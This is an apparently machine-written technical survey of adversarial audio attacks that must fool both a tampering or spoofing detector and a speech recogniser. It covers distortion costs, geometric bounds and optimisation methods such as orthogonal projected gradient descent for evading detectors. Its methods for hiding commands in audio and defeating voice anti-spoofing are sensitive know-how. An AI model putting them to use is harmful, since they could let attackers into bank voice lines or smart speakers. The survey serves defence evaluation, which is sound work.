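# Passing an acoustic detector and a speech-recognition check with one recording: joint attacks and what they cost the attacker

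## The two checks, the attacker and the measures of cost

Automatic speech recognition software converts recorded speech into text. Phones, cars, call centres and smart speakers use it, and in some of them the text can unlock a door or place an order. Since about 2017 researchers have known how to change the transcript of an ordinary-sounding recording by adding a faint, computed signal that a human listener barely notices. One response is a *two-stage defence*, which accepts a recording only if it passes two checks. An *acoustic detector* analyses the sound itself, for instance to determine whether it contains a wake word, is synthetic, or shows traces of tampering. A *speech-recognition check* tests the transcript, which must match an expected phrase or stay the same when the system cuts or filters the audio or runs a different recogniser on it. The attacker needs one altered recording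 that passes both checks, and how much harder that is than passing one is an open question.

### From a waveform to a transcript

Digital speech is a list of numbers. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), takes 16,000 of them for each second of audio. A preprocessing step divides these into 50 frames and summarises the frequencies in each. For each frame, a neural network then outputs a probability for every possible character (the letters, a space, and a "blank" symbol).

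Most letters last longer than a frame, so the output has far more entries than the sentence has letters. A rule called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) closes the gap: merge every run of the same symbol into one, then delete the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "hh-e-ll-lo" becomes "hello". Many such frame-by-frame sequences, or alignments, collapse to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase *p* is the sum over all of them:

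$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p)} \prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here *x* is the recording, Π(*p*) is the set of alignments that collapse to *p*, and *f(x)* with indices *i* and *c* is the probability of character *c* in frame *i*. An exact search for the most probable phrase would take far too long, so decoders approximate it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable symbol in each frame and collapses the result. Beam search tracks several alignments at once and picks the phrase they make most likely.

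Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, instead uses an encoder to turn a stretch of audio into an internal representation, and a decoder to emit word pieces one at a time from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, each conditioned on the ones before. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues found in *TransferBreaker* (2026) that the two designs also fail differently. Errors in a CTC model tend to stay local, whereas Whisper, when disturbed, can repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one case, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit. A check that only tests whether a transcript looks like normal language would pass such text.

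Every step from samples to probabilities is differentiable, so anyone with the model can compute a gradient that shows how a small change in each sample would raise or lower the probability of any phrase. Developers use gradients to train the network, and an attacker uses them to build a *perturbation*, written δ, and submits *x* + δ in place of *x*. A *targeted* attack forces one chosen output, while an *untargeted* attack only makes the output wrong.

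### Three arrangements with two checks

A smart speaker runs a small wake-word detector all the time and starts transcribing only after the detector fires. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a command in a piece of music. The unaltered music fails both checks because it contains neither the wake word nor the command, so the perturbation δ has to add both.

A transcription service may instead guard its recogniser with a detector of tampered audio. In their survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguish defences that strengthen a component, those that add a detection layer, and those that vary the input or the model and compare the outputs. The unaltered recording already passes the detector, and only the perturbation δ triggers it. The attacker therefore has to move δ away from zero to produce the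 target phrase, while keeping it close enough to zero to avoid detection.

The remaining arrangement is the spoken passphrase, as on a bank's telephone line. A recogniser checks the wording, and a *countermeasure*, a detector of synthetic, converted or replayed speech used alongside speaker verification, checks that the voice is genuine. An attacker with a voice-cloning tool starts with the right words in roughly the right voice. Only the countermeasure rejects this recording, so δ has to defeat it while keeping the transcript correct.

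The starting point therefore matters a good deal. The attacker may start with a recording that passes neither check, or with a recording that already passes one and must be made to pass the other without failing the first. There is no reason to expect these two tasks to be equally hard.

### The attack on a single check

Estimating how much harder a joint attack is requires a baseline, usually the 2018 attack by Carlini and Wagner. The best earlier targeted attack could only make a recognizer output phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner, who had full access to the model, aimed to make Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech output any phrase they chose.

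Ideally one would look for the quietest δ for which the transcript equals the target *t*. But a transcript either equals *t* or does not, and a condition of that kind gives an optimiser no direction to move in. They solved a softer problem:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The term ℓ is the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the target phrase. The squared norm penalises the size of δ, and the constant *c* sets the relative weight of the two terms. The ceiling τ limits the loudest sample of the perturbation relative to the loudest sample of the recording. The procedure starts with a large τ, finds a solution, then lowers τ and repeats the search until it finds no solution.

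They took the first 100 test clips of Mozilla's Common Voice collection, chose ten wrong transcripts for each as targets, and counted an attempt as a success only if the output matched the target exactly. Every attempt succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the perturbation's peak was about 3 per cent of the original's, with a 95 per cent interval from −15 to −45 dB. Each additional character in the target added roughly 0.1 dB of distortion. Producing one example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

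A refined loss, which stops rewarding a character once it is the most probable in its frame, lowered the mean to −38 dB. These quieter examples were reliable only against greedy decoding; under beam search the transcript often came close to the target without matching it. The examples were quieter because the attack was fitted more tightly to one decoder, which may not be possible for an attacker who must also pass a second check.

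Difficulty also varied with the task. Hiding a phrase in classical music required four times as many optimisation steps and a mean distortion of −20 dB. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easier than making it transcribe a chosen phrase, and required distortion below −45 dB.

A little random noise destroyed the target transcript of the basic examples, even at a level that left normal recordings unaffected. Making the examples resistant to such noise raised the distortion by about 10 dB (roughly three times the amplitude), and making them resistant to MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB (roughly five and a half times). These figures are early measurements of how much δ grows when it must meet a second requirement, though the requirement here was to survive a transformation rather than to pass a detector. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

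### Whether it still works

DeepSpeech is an old design. In *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of recognisers, the models with the lowest average error on short English recordings paired a Conformer encoder (a network that mixes convolution with attention) with a transformer or large language model as decoder. The best CTC model ranked 34th. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, caution that each generation of recognisers decodes differently, so a weakness in one may not appear in the next. The newer models tolerate everyday noise, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which this tolerance did not automatically bring resistance to attack.

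Targeted attacks still succeed under some conditions. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports exact matches in all 90 trials on each of four newer recognisers, with quiet perturbations. However, each recording contained two voices speaking different commands at once, and the target was one of those commands, so the attack had to erase words rather than add new ones. In the same study, the 2018 method reached 44 per cent on one of these recognisers, starting from the voice that did not speak the target. This is some evidence that forcing new words has become harder, but it does not measure the change, because the carriers, phrases and settings all differ from those of 2018.

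Attacks played through the air are still difficult. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised one perturbation across more than 700 simulated rooms, penalising added sound that the original would not mask from human hearing. The best version took 11.5 hours to compute and produced the exact target in four out of ten playbacks, using one loudspeaker and one laptop. Listeners could still hear it as noise.

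For untargeted attacks the recent evidence is much broader. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on publicly available recognisers and applied them to fine-tuned versions, which they treated as closed. Across four models and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked the front ends that feed language-model-based recognisers. With a considerably louder perturbation, and without access to the internals of either model, they raised the word error rate on one English test set from about 2 per cent to 27 per cent for Qwen3-ASR and 46 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe. Xie and colleagues' attack uses only the speech so far and a language model's guess at what comes next, and it raised wav2vec 2.0's word error rate from 2 to 36 per cent. These results show that current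 recognisers are easy to disrupt, but they do not establish that an attacker can force an arbitrary phrase on the newest of them as quietly as in 2018.

### Measures

*Word error rate* (WER) compares a transcript with a reference:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and *N* is the number of words in the reference. If "open the door" comes out as "open a door now", WER is 2/3, or 67 per cent. Insertions can push it above 100 per cent. *Character error rate* (CER) is the same calculation on characters.

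Neither figure shows whether a targeted attack worked, so Carlini and Wagner required an exact match. For untargeted attacks, the threshold for success is arbitrary. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025), for example, counts an attack as successful when more than half the characters differ. Success rates are not comparable between papers that define success differently.

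*Signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

A lower SNR means a louder perturbation. At Nafez and colleagues' limit of 27 dB, δ has about 1/500 of the power of the speech; at Zhang and colleagues' 16 dB, it has about 1/40. *Segmental SNR* is the average of the SNRs of short frames, usually 10 to 30 milliseconds long. It reflects a steady hiss better than the overall SNR does, because the hiss is most noticeable in the pauses, while loud vowels dominate the total energy. Nafez and colleagues concede that their perturbations may be faintly audible in the pauses.

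The *dB distortion* of the 2018 attack compares peaks, not energies:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\max_i|\delta_i| - 20\log_{10}\max_i|x_i|$$

Here more negative means quieter, so −31 dB and an SNR of 31 dB look alike, but they measure different things and there is no fixed conversion between them. Both are also poor measures of what people notice. Chen and colleagues make this objection to SNR, and Xie and colleagues make it to limits on the size of individual samples.

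Acoustic detectors have their own measures, based on the score a detector assigns each recording and the threshold its operator sets. For a tampering detector, the *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine recordings that it flags. For a wake-word detector, it is the share of other sounds that wake the device. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine users. The *ROC curve* plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* is the probability that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random genuine recording, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector with a high area can still miss most attacks at the very low false-positive rate a busy service needs. Work on voice genuineness often reports the *equal error rate* instead, which is the error rate at the threshold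 where the share of genuine speech rejected equals the share of fakes accepted.

### What the attacker knows, pays and wants

A *white-box* attacker has access to the models' internals and gradients. A *black-box* attacker sees only their outputs, and either queries the system repeatedly or builds the attack on another model and hopes it will *transfer*. An *adaptive* attacker, who may be white-box or black-box, designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. This knowledge makes a large difference. Nafez and colleagues trained a Polish version of Whisper to resist transferred attacks. Its WER was 24 per cent against perturbations built on the public model alone, 44 per cent when the attacker knew the training method and imitated it on other data, and 58 per cent when the attacker had the defended model itself. Testing a second check only against attackers who don't know about it therefore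 doesn't show how much harder it makes an attack for those who do.

That price can take four forms:

- distortion, a louder δ;
- computation, more optimisation steps or hours;
- queries, more calls to a system that the attacker cannot inspect;
- lost success, fewer attempts that work within a fixed budget.

The four measures of cost trade off against one another. An attacker who does not make δ louder may need more hours or fail more often, so a study that reports only one measure can miss the cost entirely.

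*Added cost* is how much more an attacker needs to pass both checks than to pass the more demanding one alone. For distortion, let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the smallest amounts that pass each check separately and *D*₁₂ the smallest amount that passes both. Any perturbation δ that passes both checks also passes each one, so *D*₁₂ is at least max(*D*₁, *D*₂). The added cost is *D*₁₂ − max(*D*₁, *D*₂), which may be zero, depending on how the acceptable perturbations for the two checks overlap. Real optimisers stop short of the true minimum, so measured differences can be too high or too low.

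All of this assumes that the attacker wants the system to accept a chosen phrase. The second check then applies in full, because the transcript must be exactly right, and the recording must also pass the detector.

Making the system mishear is less demanding, since any sufficiently wrong transcript will do. Nafez and colleagues give evasion of content moderation, keyword search and audit logs as reasons to want this. The recording must still pass the second check, so the tampering detector must not flag it or the wake word must still register, depending on the check.

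An attacker who wants the system to reject a genuine user needs to spoil only the easier of the two checks, because acceptance requires passing both. Adding a check therefore never makes this attack harder, and may make it easier. Chen and colleagues give the example of audio that stops people from waking their own devices, and the 2018 silence result suggests that suppression was already the easier attack against a recogniser alone. Suppression remains possible on newer models. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that suppress part of Whisper's output, and finds that a simple low-pass filter, which removes the higher frequencies before transcription, may be an effective defence.

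## What theory says about satisfying two constraints

Some limits on how much harder a second check makes the attack follow from geometry alone. Others come from theorems about image classifiers, which apply to speech only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

### The defence as an intersection

Let *s*(*x* + δ) be the detector's score, with lower values more acceptable, and θ the operator's threshold. Let *T*(*x* + δ) be the transcript and *P* the set of transcripts that the speech-recognition check allows. The system accepts *x* + δ only if

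$$s(x+\delta)\le\theta \quad\text{and}\quad T(x+\delta)\in P$$

Write *A*₁ for the set of perturbations that meet the first condition and *A*₂ for the set that meet the second. The attacker needs a δ in both, and the smallest has size

$$D_{12}=\min_{\delta\in A_1\cap A_2}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\;\ge\;\max(D_1,D_2)$$

The definition of added cost is based on this inequality. The two sides are equal when the quietest perturbation that passes the harder check also passes the easier one.

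There is no matching upper limit, since the two sets can lie on opposite sides of the original recording. If the attacker has a distortion budget ε, the attack is possible only when the intersection contains a perturbation no louder than ε. This condition can fail even when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both below ε, so an attacker who could beat either check alone may be unable to beat both with one recording.

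All of this assumes that a recording must pass both checks. Averaging two outputs can make a system less resistant than one of them alone. In *Hear No Evil*, Das and Chau (2022) built recognisers that combined the scores of a CTC stage and a decoder in a weighted sum. They measured the word error rate between the output and the attacker's phrase, so a higher figure means a more resistant recogniser. After 2,000 optimisation steps, it was 50 per cent for the decoder alone, 7 per cent for CTC alone, and between 19 and 37 per cent for three weighted sums. The attacker could raise the score from the weaker CTC stage enough to outweigh the decoder's score in the sum. A system that requires both passes does not have this flaw, because at fixed thresholds it is never easier to beat than its harder check.

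Adding a second check also changes the attacker's optimisation problem, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain for image classifiers protected by a detector in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. With one check, the attacker can minimise its loss with the distortion budget, a simple convex ball, as the only constraint. With two, at least one constraint must involve a neural network, which ordinary gradient descent does not handle directly. Attackers therefore resort to minimising a weighted sum of the two losses or taking steps that target one check at a time.

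### Two flat boundaries

A simple case shows what makes passing both checks harder than passing one. Suppose each check has a flat boundary, so it accepts a half-space. The first check accepts a perturbation δ when **n**₁·δ ≥ *a*, where **n**₁ is the unit vector pointing straight toward the accepting side and *a* is the distance to the boundary. The second accepts when **n**₂·δ ≥ *b*, with **n**₂ and *b* defined the same way. Let *c* = **n**₁·**n**₂ be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. When *c* is negative, the gradients conflict, meaning that a small step along either vector helps with its own check but hurts with the other.

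The smallest joint perturbation is a combination of **n**₁ and **n**₂, because any component at right angles to both adds length and helps with neither. Requiring it to land exactly on both boundaries gives two linear equations, and their solution has length

$$D_{12}=\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2-2abc}{1-c^2}}\qquad\text{if } a>bc \text{ and } b>ac$$

If *a* ≤ *bc*, the quietest perturbation that passes the second check also passes the first, so *D*₁₂ = *b*. Likewise, *D*₁₂ = *a* if *b* ≤ *ac*. When both checks are equally hard, with *a* = *b* = 1, the results are as follows.

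| Angle between the directions | Cosine *c* | Smallest joint perturbation | Increase over one check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.2 dB |
| 90° | 0 | 1.41 | 3 dB |
| 120° | −0.5 | 2 | 6 dB |
| 154° | −0.9 | 4.47 | 13 dB |

The increase is modest until the directions are strongly opposed, then grows without limit as *c* approaches −1. At *c* = −1 the half-spaces don't overlap, so no perturbation passes both checks.

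If one check is much harder than the other, it mostly determines the joint minimum. With *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the joint minimum is 3.16, only 5 per cent more than for the harder check alone. At *c* = 0.5 the easier check adds nothing. At *c* = −0.5, where the checks conflict, the minimum rises to 4.16, which is 39 per cent more than for the harder check alone. Adding a weak second check therefore gives little extra protection unless it conflicts with the first.

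Only measurements on real models can settle the value of *c*. A detector and a recogniser both respond to features of speech, so there is no particular reason to treat their directions as random. If the directions were random, they would be almost exactly at right angles, because in 16,000 dimensions (the number of samples in a second of audio) the cosine between two random directions is typically within 0.02 of zero. Passing both checks would then add about 3 dB at most to the perturbation level.

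### An original that already passes

A tampering detector already accepts the unaltered recording, so the attacker only has to keep it from crossing the detector's boundary. The same formula covers this case, with *b* negative. The absolute value of *b* is the slack, which is how far the recording can move towards the boundary before crossing it.

If *a* = 1 and *c* = −0.8, the direct route to the target phrase leads mostly towards the alarm, and moving a distance of 1 along it uses up 0.8 of the slack. With a slack of 0.9, the direct route doesn't reach the detector's boundary, so the joint minimum stays at 1 and the detector adds nothing to the distance required, even though the checks conflict. With a slack of 0.2, the attacker has to take a detour, and the minimum rises to 1.41. With no slack it is 1.67. If the original instead failed the detector by a distance of 1, the minimum would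 be 3.16, about double the no-slack value, with the same two boundaries. The operator can reduce the slack with a stricter threshold.

*Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies a similar problem in models with several outputs, where the attacker wants to degrade some outputs and leave the rest unchanged. Most earlier attacks on such models tried to damage every output at once.

The numbers for flat boundaries are only illustrative, because real decision regions are curved, and curvature can help or hurt the attacker. With flat boundaries, a loud enough perturbation always passes unless *c* = −1. But a detector may accept only a bounded region around natural speech, and making δ louder then takes the recording outside it. However, many alignments collapse to the same phrase, so there may be many ways to reach *A*₂, and the attacker needs only one that also satisfies the detector.

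### Why pass rates do not multiply

An attacker with an optimiser searches for a recording that passes both checks, so success depends on whether such a recording exists within the budget and whether the search can find it. How rare it is among other recordings matters little. Suppose 1 per cent of attack recordings get past the detector and 1 per cent produce an acceptable transcript. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, but this is the attacker's chance of success with each recording only if the two outcomes are independent and the attacker submits recordings blindly.

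Even for a fixed collection of recordings the product is only one possibility. If a share *p* passes the first check and a share *q* passes the second, the share that passes both lies in the range

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p,q)$$

If the probabilities of passing the two checks are *p* = *q* = 0.01, the probability of passing both can be anywhere from zero to 1 per cent. The upper end is a hundred times the product *pq*. If *p* = *q* = 0.9, the probability of passing both is between 80 and 90 per cent.

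The lower bound applies only when *p* and *q* are measured on the same altered recordings. Papers often report success rates for two separate attacks, each with its own δ built for one check. Even if both rates are 100 per cent, they guarantee nothing about a joint attack. For the half-spaces at *c* = −0.9 with a budget of 2, every attempt on a single check succeeds, but every joint attempt fails. The upper bound still applies to separate attacks, provided that *p* and *q* are the best rates any attacker could achieve within the budget.

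In practice, rates measured on fixed attacks have poorly predicted what an adaptive attacker can do. One defence that Bryniarski and colleagues examined plants artificial patterns in an image classifier during training. Attack optimisers tend to arrive at these patterns, and a detector checks for their signature. The original evaluation reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent. Bryniarski and colleagues reached 100 per cent under the same distortion limit, with the detector set to flag 5 per cent of genuine images.

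In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, even though the designers had already tested almost all of them against adaptive attacks. The 13 included an ensemble of models and a consistency check on speech transcripts. In several of the more complicated defences, one or two components determined the result, so attacking those was enough.

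### What genuine users pay

Every check also wrongly rejects some genuine users. If the detector rejects 2 per cent of them and the speech-recognition check rejects 3 per cent, together they reject between 3 and 5 per cent, depending on how many users fail both.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) adds up errors in the same way to score published image detectors. For one of them, the classifier was wrong on 5 per cent of unaltered images, while the detector missed up to 19 per cent of attacks and flagged up to 20 per cent of unaltered images. In the worst case these errors sum to 44 per cent, which leaves a guaranteed accuracy of 56 per cent. False alarms account for slightly more of this total than missed attacks. The sum is pessimistic because it counts an image twice when two of the errors affect it.

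A second check is guaranteed not to make acceptance easier for an attacker only if the first threshold stays where it was. An operator who can tolerate 1 per cent false rejections in total, and whose first check already produces that many, has to relax that check to add another. In the flat-boundary picture, relaxing a check moves its boundary closer to the original recording. Suppose that one strict check has its boundary at distance 1 and that two relaxed checks have theirs at 0.8 each. With *c* = 0, the attacker has to move the recording a distance of 1.13 to pass both relaxed checks, slightly farther than to pass the strict one. With *c* = 0.5, the distance falls to 0.92, so the single strict check would have been better. A fair test of a two-stage defence would compare it with one check at the same total rate of false rejections.

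### Detection and robust recognition

In machine-learning terms, a recogniser guarded by a tampering detector is a classifier with an option to reject. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors for images and found most of them ineffective, which cast doubt on many researchers' assumption that rejecting an altered input is much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr's later paper gives a theorem on the same question.

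He calls a detector robust at distance ε on an input *x* if it classifies *x* correctly and either classifies correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. Rejecting the unaltered *x* counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything is not robust. A classifier that cannot reject inputs is robust at ε if it classifies every altered version within ε correctly. The theorem is that any detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2 with no higher error rate.

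The construction first runs the detector on a possibly altered input *x̂*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, the construction outputs the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of *x̂* for any input that the detector accepts and outputs the label of that input. When *x̂* lies within ε/2 of the original *x*, the search must succeed, because *x* itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is then within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*, where the detector's labels are correct by assumption. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

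A factor of two in amplitude is 6 dB. With unlimited computation, then, the option to reject lets a system withstand perturbations 6 dB louder than the best robust classifier could, and no more. (The 13 dB in the half-space example does not contradict this, since it compares a pair of checks with either of the same two models alone, and neither of them need be anywhere near the best possible.)

The theorem's construction relies on a search that is intractable for a neural network, so nobody can build the resulting classifier in practice. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One image detector was reported to have 75 per cent robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, the theorem would imply a classifier with 75 per cent at 1.45, but the best known classifier at that distance had 30 per cent. For 12 of the 14 published detectors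 he examined, the claims implied a classifier far beyond the state of the art. He points out that most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke a number of them. Mathematically guaranteed results cannot be overstated in this way, and they fit the theorem's factor of two closely. The guaranteed figure was 39 per cent for a classifier at one distance and 37 per cent for a detector at twice that distance.

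The proof works for any set of labels and any true measure of distance, so it is not limited to images. The energy of δ and its loudest sample both qualify. A measure based on which sounds mask which for a human listener may not, because it need not obey the triangle inequality. Among two-stage defences, the theorem covers only those that must never output a *wrong* transcript, which is a stronger demand than never outputting the phrase the attacker has chosen. It also assumes an unaltered recording that the system ought to accept, so it applies to the tampering detector but not to a command hidden in music or a cloned voice reading a passphrase.

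### The dispute over several tasks

A related literature asks whether a model that performs several tasks is harder to fool on all of them at once. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it is. They define vulnerability as the largest change in the tasks' average loss that a small perturbation can cause. For very small perturbations this is proportional to the length of the averaged gradient, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For *M* independent tasks, vulnerability falls as 1/√*M*. Correlation weakens the effect, and for two tasks whose gradients have correlation *c* the factor is

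$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

This is the reciprocal of the half-space result for two equally hard checks, √(2/(1+*c*)). The agreement is reassuring but not independent evidence, since both calculations treat the models as linear near the original input. Mao and colleagues' version also assumes that every task's gradient follows the same distribution with mean zero. More importantly, it uses the average loss, which an attacker can raise by ruining one task completely, whereas an attack on a two-stage defence must get past both stages.

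Their experiments used up to 11 vision tasks. On street scenes, they trained one network on three tasks and attacked all three together. Its error in estimated depth was 15 per cent lower than that of a network trained on depth alone, but its segmentation score (how well it outlines objects) improved only from 15.8 to 16.4. When they attacked one task at a time, a second training task helped in 90 of 110 pairings.

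Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the test on 935 models and confirmed the result for attacks limited by the total energy of the perturbation. The result did not hold reliably when the limit applied to the largest change in any one pixel, when the budget was larger, or when the networks were larger. When the attack targeted one task, 80 per cent of the multi-task models built on two larger networks were *more* vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. They conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how vulnerable each one is, and that adding a vulnerable task can weaken the whole model.

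They also tried giving the tasks different weights in training, which helped against a standard attack but not against a stronger one that adjusts its own step sizes. With depth as the second task, the standard attack raised the segmentation error by 52 per cent instead of 86, while the figures for the stronger attack were 92 and 91 per cent.

Ghamizi and colleagues do not entirely reject the original claim, and *GAT* (2023) later reported large gains from combining well-chosen extra tasks with training on attacked examples. For voice systems, SNR and the dB distortion measure used for the 2018 attack differ in the same way, so a second check might seem to make an attack harder by one measure but not by the other.

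The only speech experiment among these studies broadly agrees with Mao and colleagues. When Das and Chau trained recognisers on both output stages but used only the decoder to produce the transcript, the error against the attacker's phrase rose from 50 per cent to between 60 and 63 per cent. Training on accent classification as well raised it to 67 per cent. However, the error was still falling as the attack ran longer, and the decoder trained alone had stood at 93 per cent after 500 steps, so part of the extra tasks' effect may have been to delay the attack.

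All these results concern one network with several outputs, whereas most two-stage defences use separate models. That may change, since *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes newer systems in which a single audio language model judges both who is speaking and whether the words are correct. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the more of a vision network its tasks shared, the better an attack on one task carried over to the others, by a factor of 23 for attacks on segmentation and two to three for attacks on the other two tasks. Such sharing would help an attacker who has to change both outputs, but it could hinder one who has to change the transcript without disturbing the detector, because a perturbation that shifts the shared features is more likely to change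 both outputs.

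## How an attack with two goals is optimised

An attacker who faces a two-stage defence has to lower both the transcript loss and the detector's score, and needs a rule for combining them. With a poor rule, the attacker can miss a recording that passes both checks, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Adding the two losses

The usual rule is the *weighted-sum loss*. Within a distortion budget ε, the attacker minimises

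$$\ell(x+\delta,\,t)+\lambda\,s(x+\delta)$$

where ℓ is the transcript loss, *s* is the detector's score and λ is the weight on the detector.

A badly chosen λ uses too much of the budget on one check. Suppose the two checks have flat boundaries at right angles, each at distance 1, and the budget is 1.5. A perturbation of 1.41 could pass both, but minimising the weighted sum finds one that does only if λ is between about 0.89 and 1.12. At λ = 2, δ moves 1.34 towards the detector's boundary, more than it needs, and only 0.67 towards the recogniser's, which is too little. If the detector's scores ran on a scale ten times larger, λ would have to be between 0.089 and 0.112.

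If the boundaries are curved, there may be no value of λ that works. The table compares three altered recordings, with both losses shifted so that zero or less means a pass.

| Recording | Transcript loss | Detector score | Sum, λ = 0.25 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 | −0.25 | −4 | −19 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1.25 | −2 | −5 |
| C | −5 | 1 | −4.75 | −4 | −1 |

Only B passes both checks, but no value of λ makes it the minimum, because its sum is lower than A's only when λ is below 0.5 and lower than C's only when λ is above 2. At λ = 4 the minimum is A, which passes the detector by a much wider margin than it needs but does not produce the target transcript. Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste*. They add that the right λ can change during a search, so a value that works at the end may be wrong at the start.

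Adding more terms to the loss makes the attack harder to optimise. The designers of one image detector tested it with an attack that used a sum of four losses, only one of which had a weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term outweighed the others, and dropped the sum. They instead made an altered image that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, then searched the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. On one dataset, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

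The unweighted sum of the two goals is still in use. *USAD* (2026) proposes an image detector and tests it with an attack that maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic.

### Switching a loss off

A simple repair is to stop rewarding a check once the recording passes it:

$$\max(\ell,0)+\lambda\max(s,0)$$

At λ = 1 this gives A and C a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0, and B remains the minimum for every positive λ. If the boundaries are flat and a joint solution lies within the budget, descent with any positive weight reaches it in principle. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, where descent can stall at a point where the weighted gradients of the two losses cancel, before the recording has passed either check.

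The penalty also vanishes at the boundary, which leaves a recording that only just passes. Attackers therefore often keep the loss active until the recording is a small margin past the boundary. The CTC loss has no fixed value at which the transcript becomes correct, so the attacker has to decode the recording to find out whether to switch that term off.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner avoided a second loss by merging an image classifier and its detector into one function. They treated "tampered" as an extra class with the score

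$$(Z_D+1)\cdot\max_j Z_{F,j}$$

where *Z*_D is the detector's raw output, positive for a suspicious image, and *Z*_F,j is the classifier's score for class *j*. As long as the best ordinary score is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector fires. The attacker can then run the standard attack on a single check. Carlini and Wagner kept the function close to linear on purpose, since no single constant suits a loss that varies by several orders of magnitude. The trick does not carry over directly to speech, where the output is a whole sentence and not one class from a short list.

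### One check at a time

The *selective* method of Bryniarski and colleagues removes the weight λ. Each step lowers the detector's score if the model already gives the target output, and the classifier's loss otherwise. Because no step combines the two, a difference in their scales no longer matters much.

Gradient conflict slows the attack. Suppose the directions that help the two checks have a cosine *c* of −0.9. A step of length 1 for one check gains 1 there and loses 0.9 on the other. After one step for each, both have gained only 0.1, because each step cancels most of the other's gain.

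*Orthogonal* steps reduce the damage. Before a step on the transcript, the attacker subtracts the part of its gradient that lies along the detector's gradient:

$$u=\nabla\ell-\frac{\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla s}{\lVert\nabla s\rVert^2}\,\nabla s$$

A small step against *u* lowers the transcript loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Steps on the detector work the same way with the roles reversed. At *c* = −0.9, taking one orthogonal step of length 1 for each check gains 0.44 on both, more than four times the selective method's 0.1. On flat boundaries, the two methods' pairs of steps add up to the same direction, so the orthogonal method reduces computation but not distortion.

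When the gradients point in similar directions, the subtraction removes the part of the step that would have helped both checks. At *c* = 0.5, two selective steps gain 1.5 on each check, while two orthogonal steps gain 0.87. The subtraction also protects the other check only when steps are small, and clipping δ back into the distortion budget can undo that protection.

### The set of best trade-offs

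Other methods look for the *Pareto front*, the set of recordings for which lowering one loss would raise the other. If A, B and C were the only candidates, all three would be on the front, but minimising a weighted sum of the losses would never select B, because it lies in a dent between the other two.

One gradient-based version finds, at each step, the shortest weighted average of the two gradients:

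$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\lVert\alpha\nabla\ell+(1-\alpha)\nabla s\rVert$$

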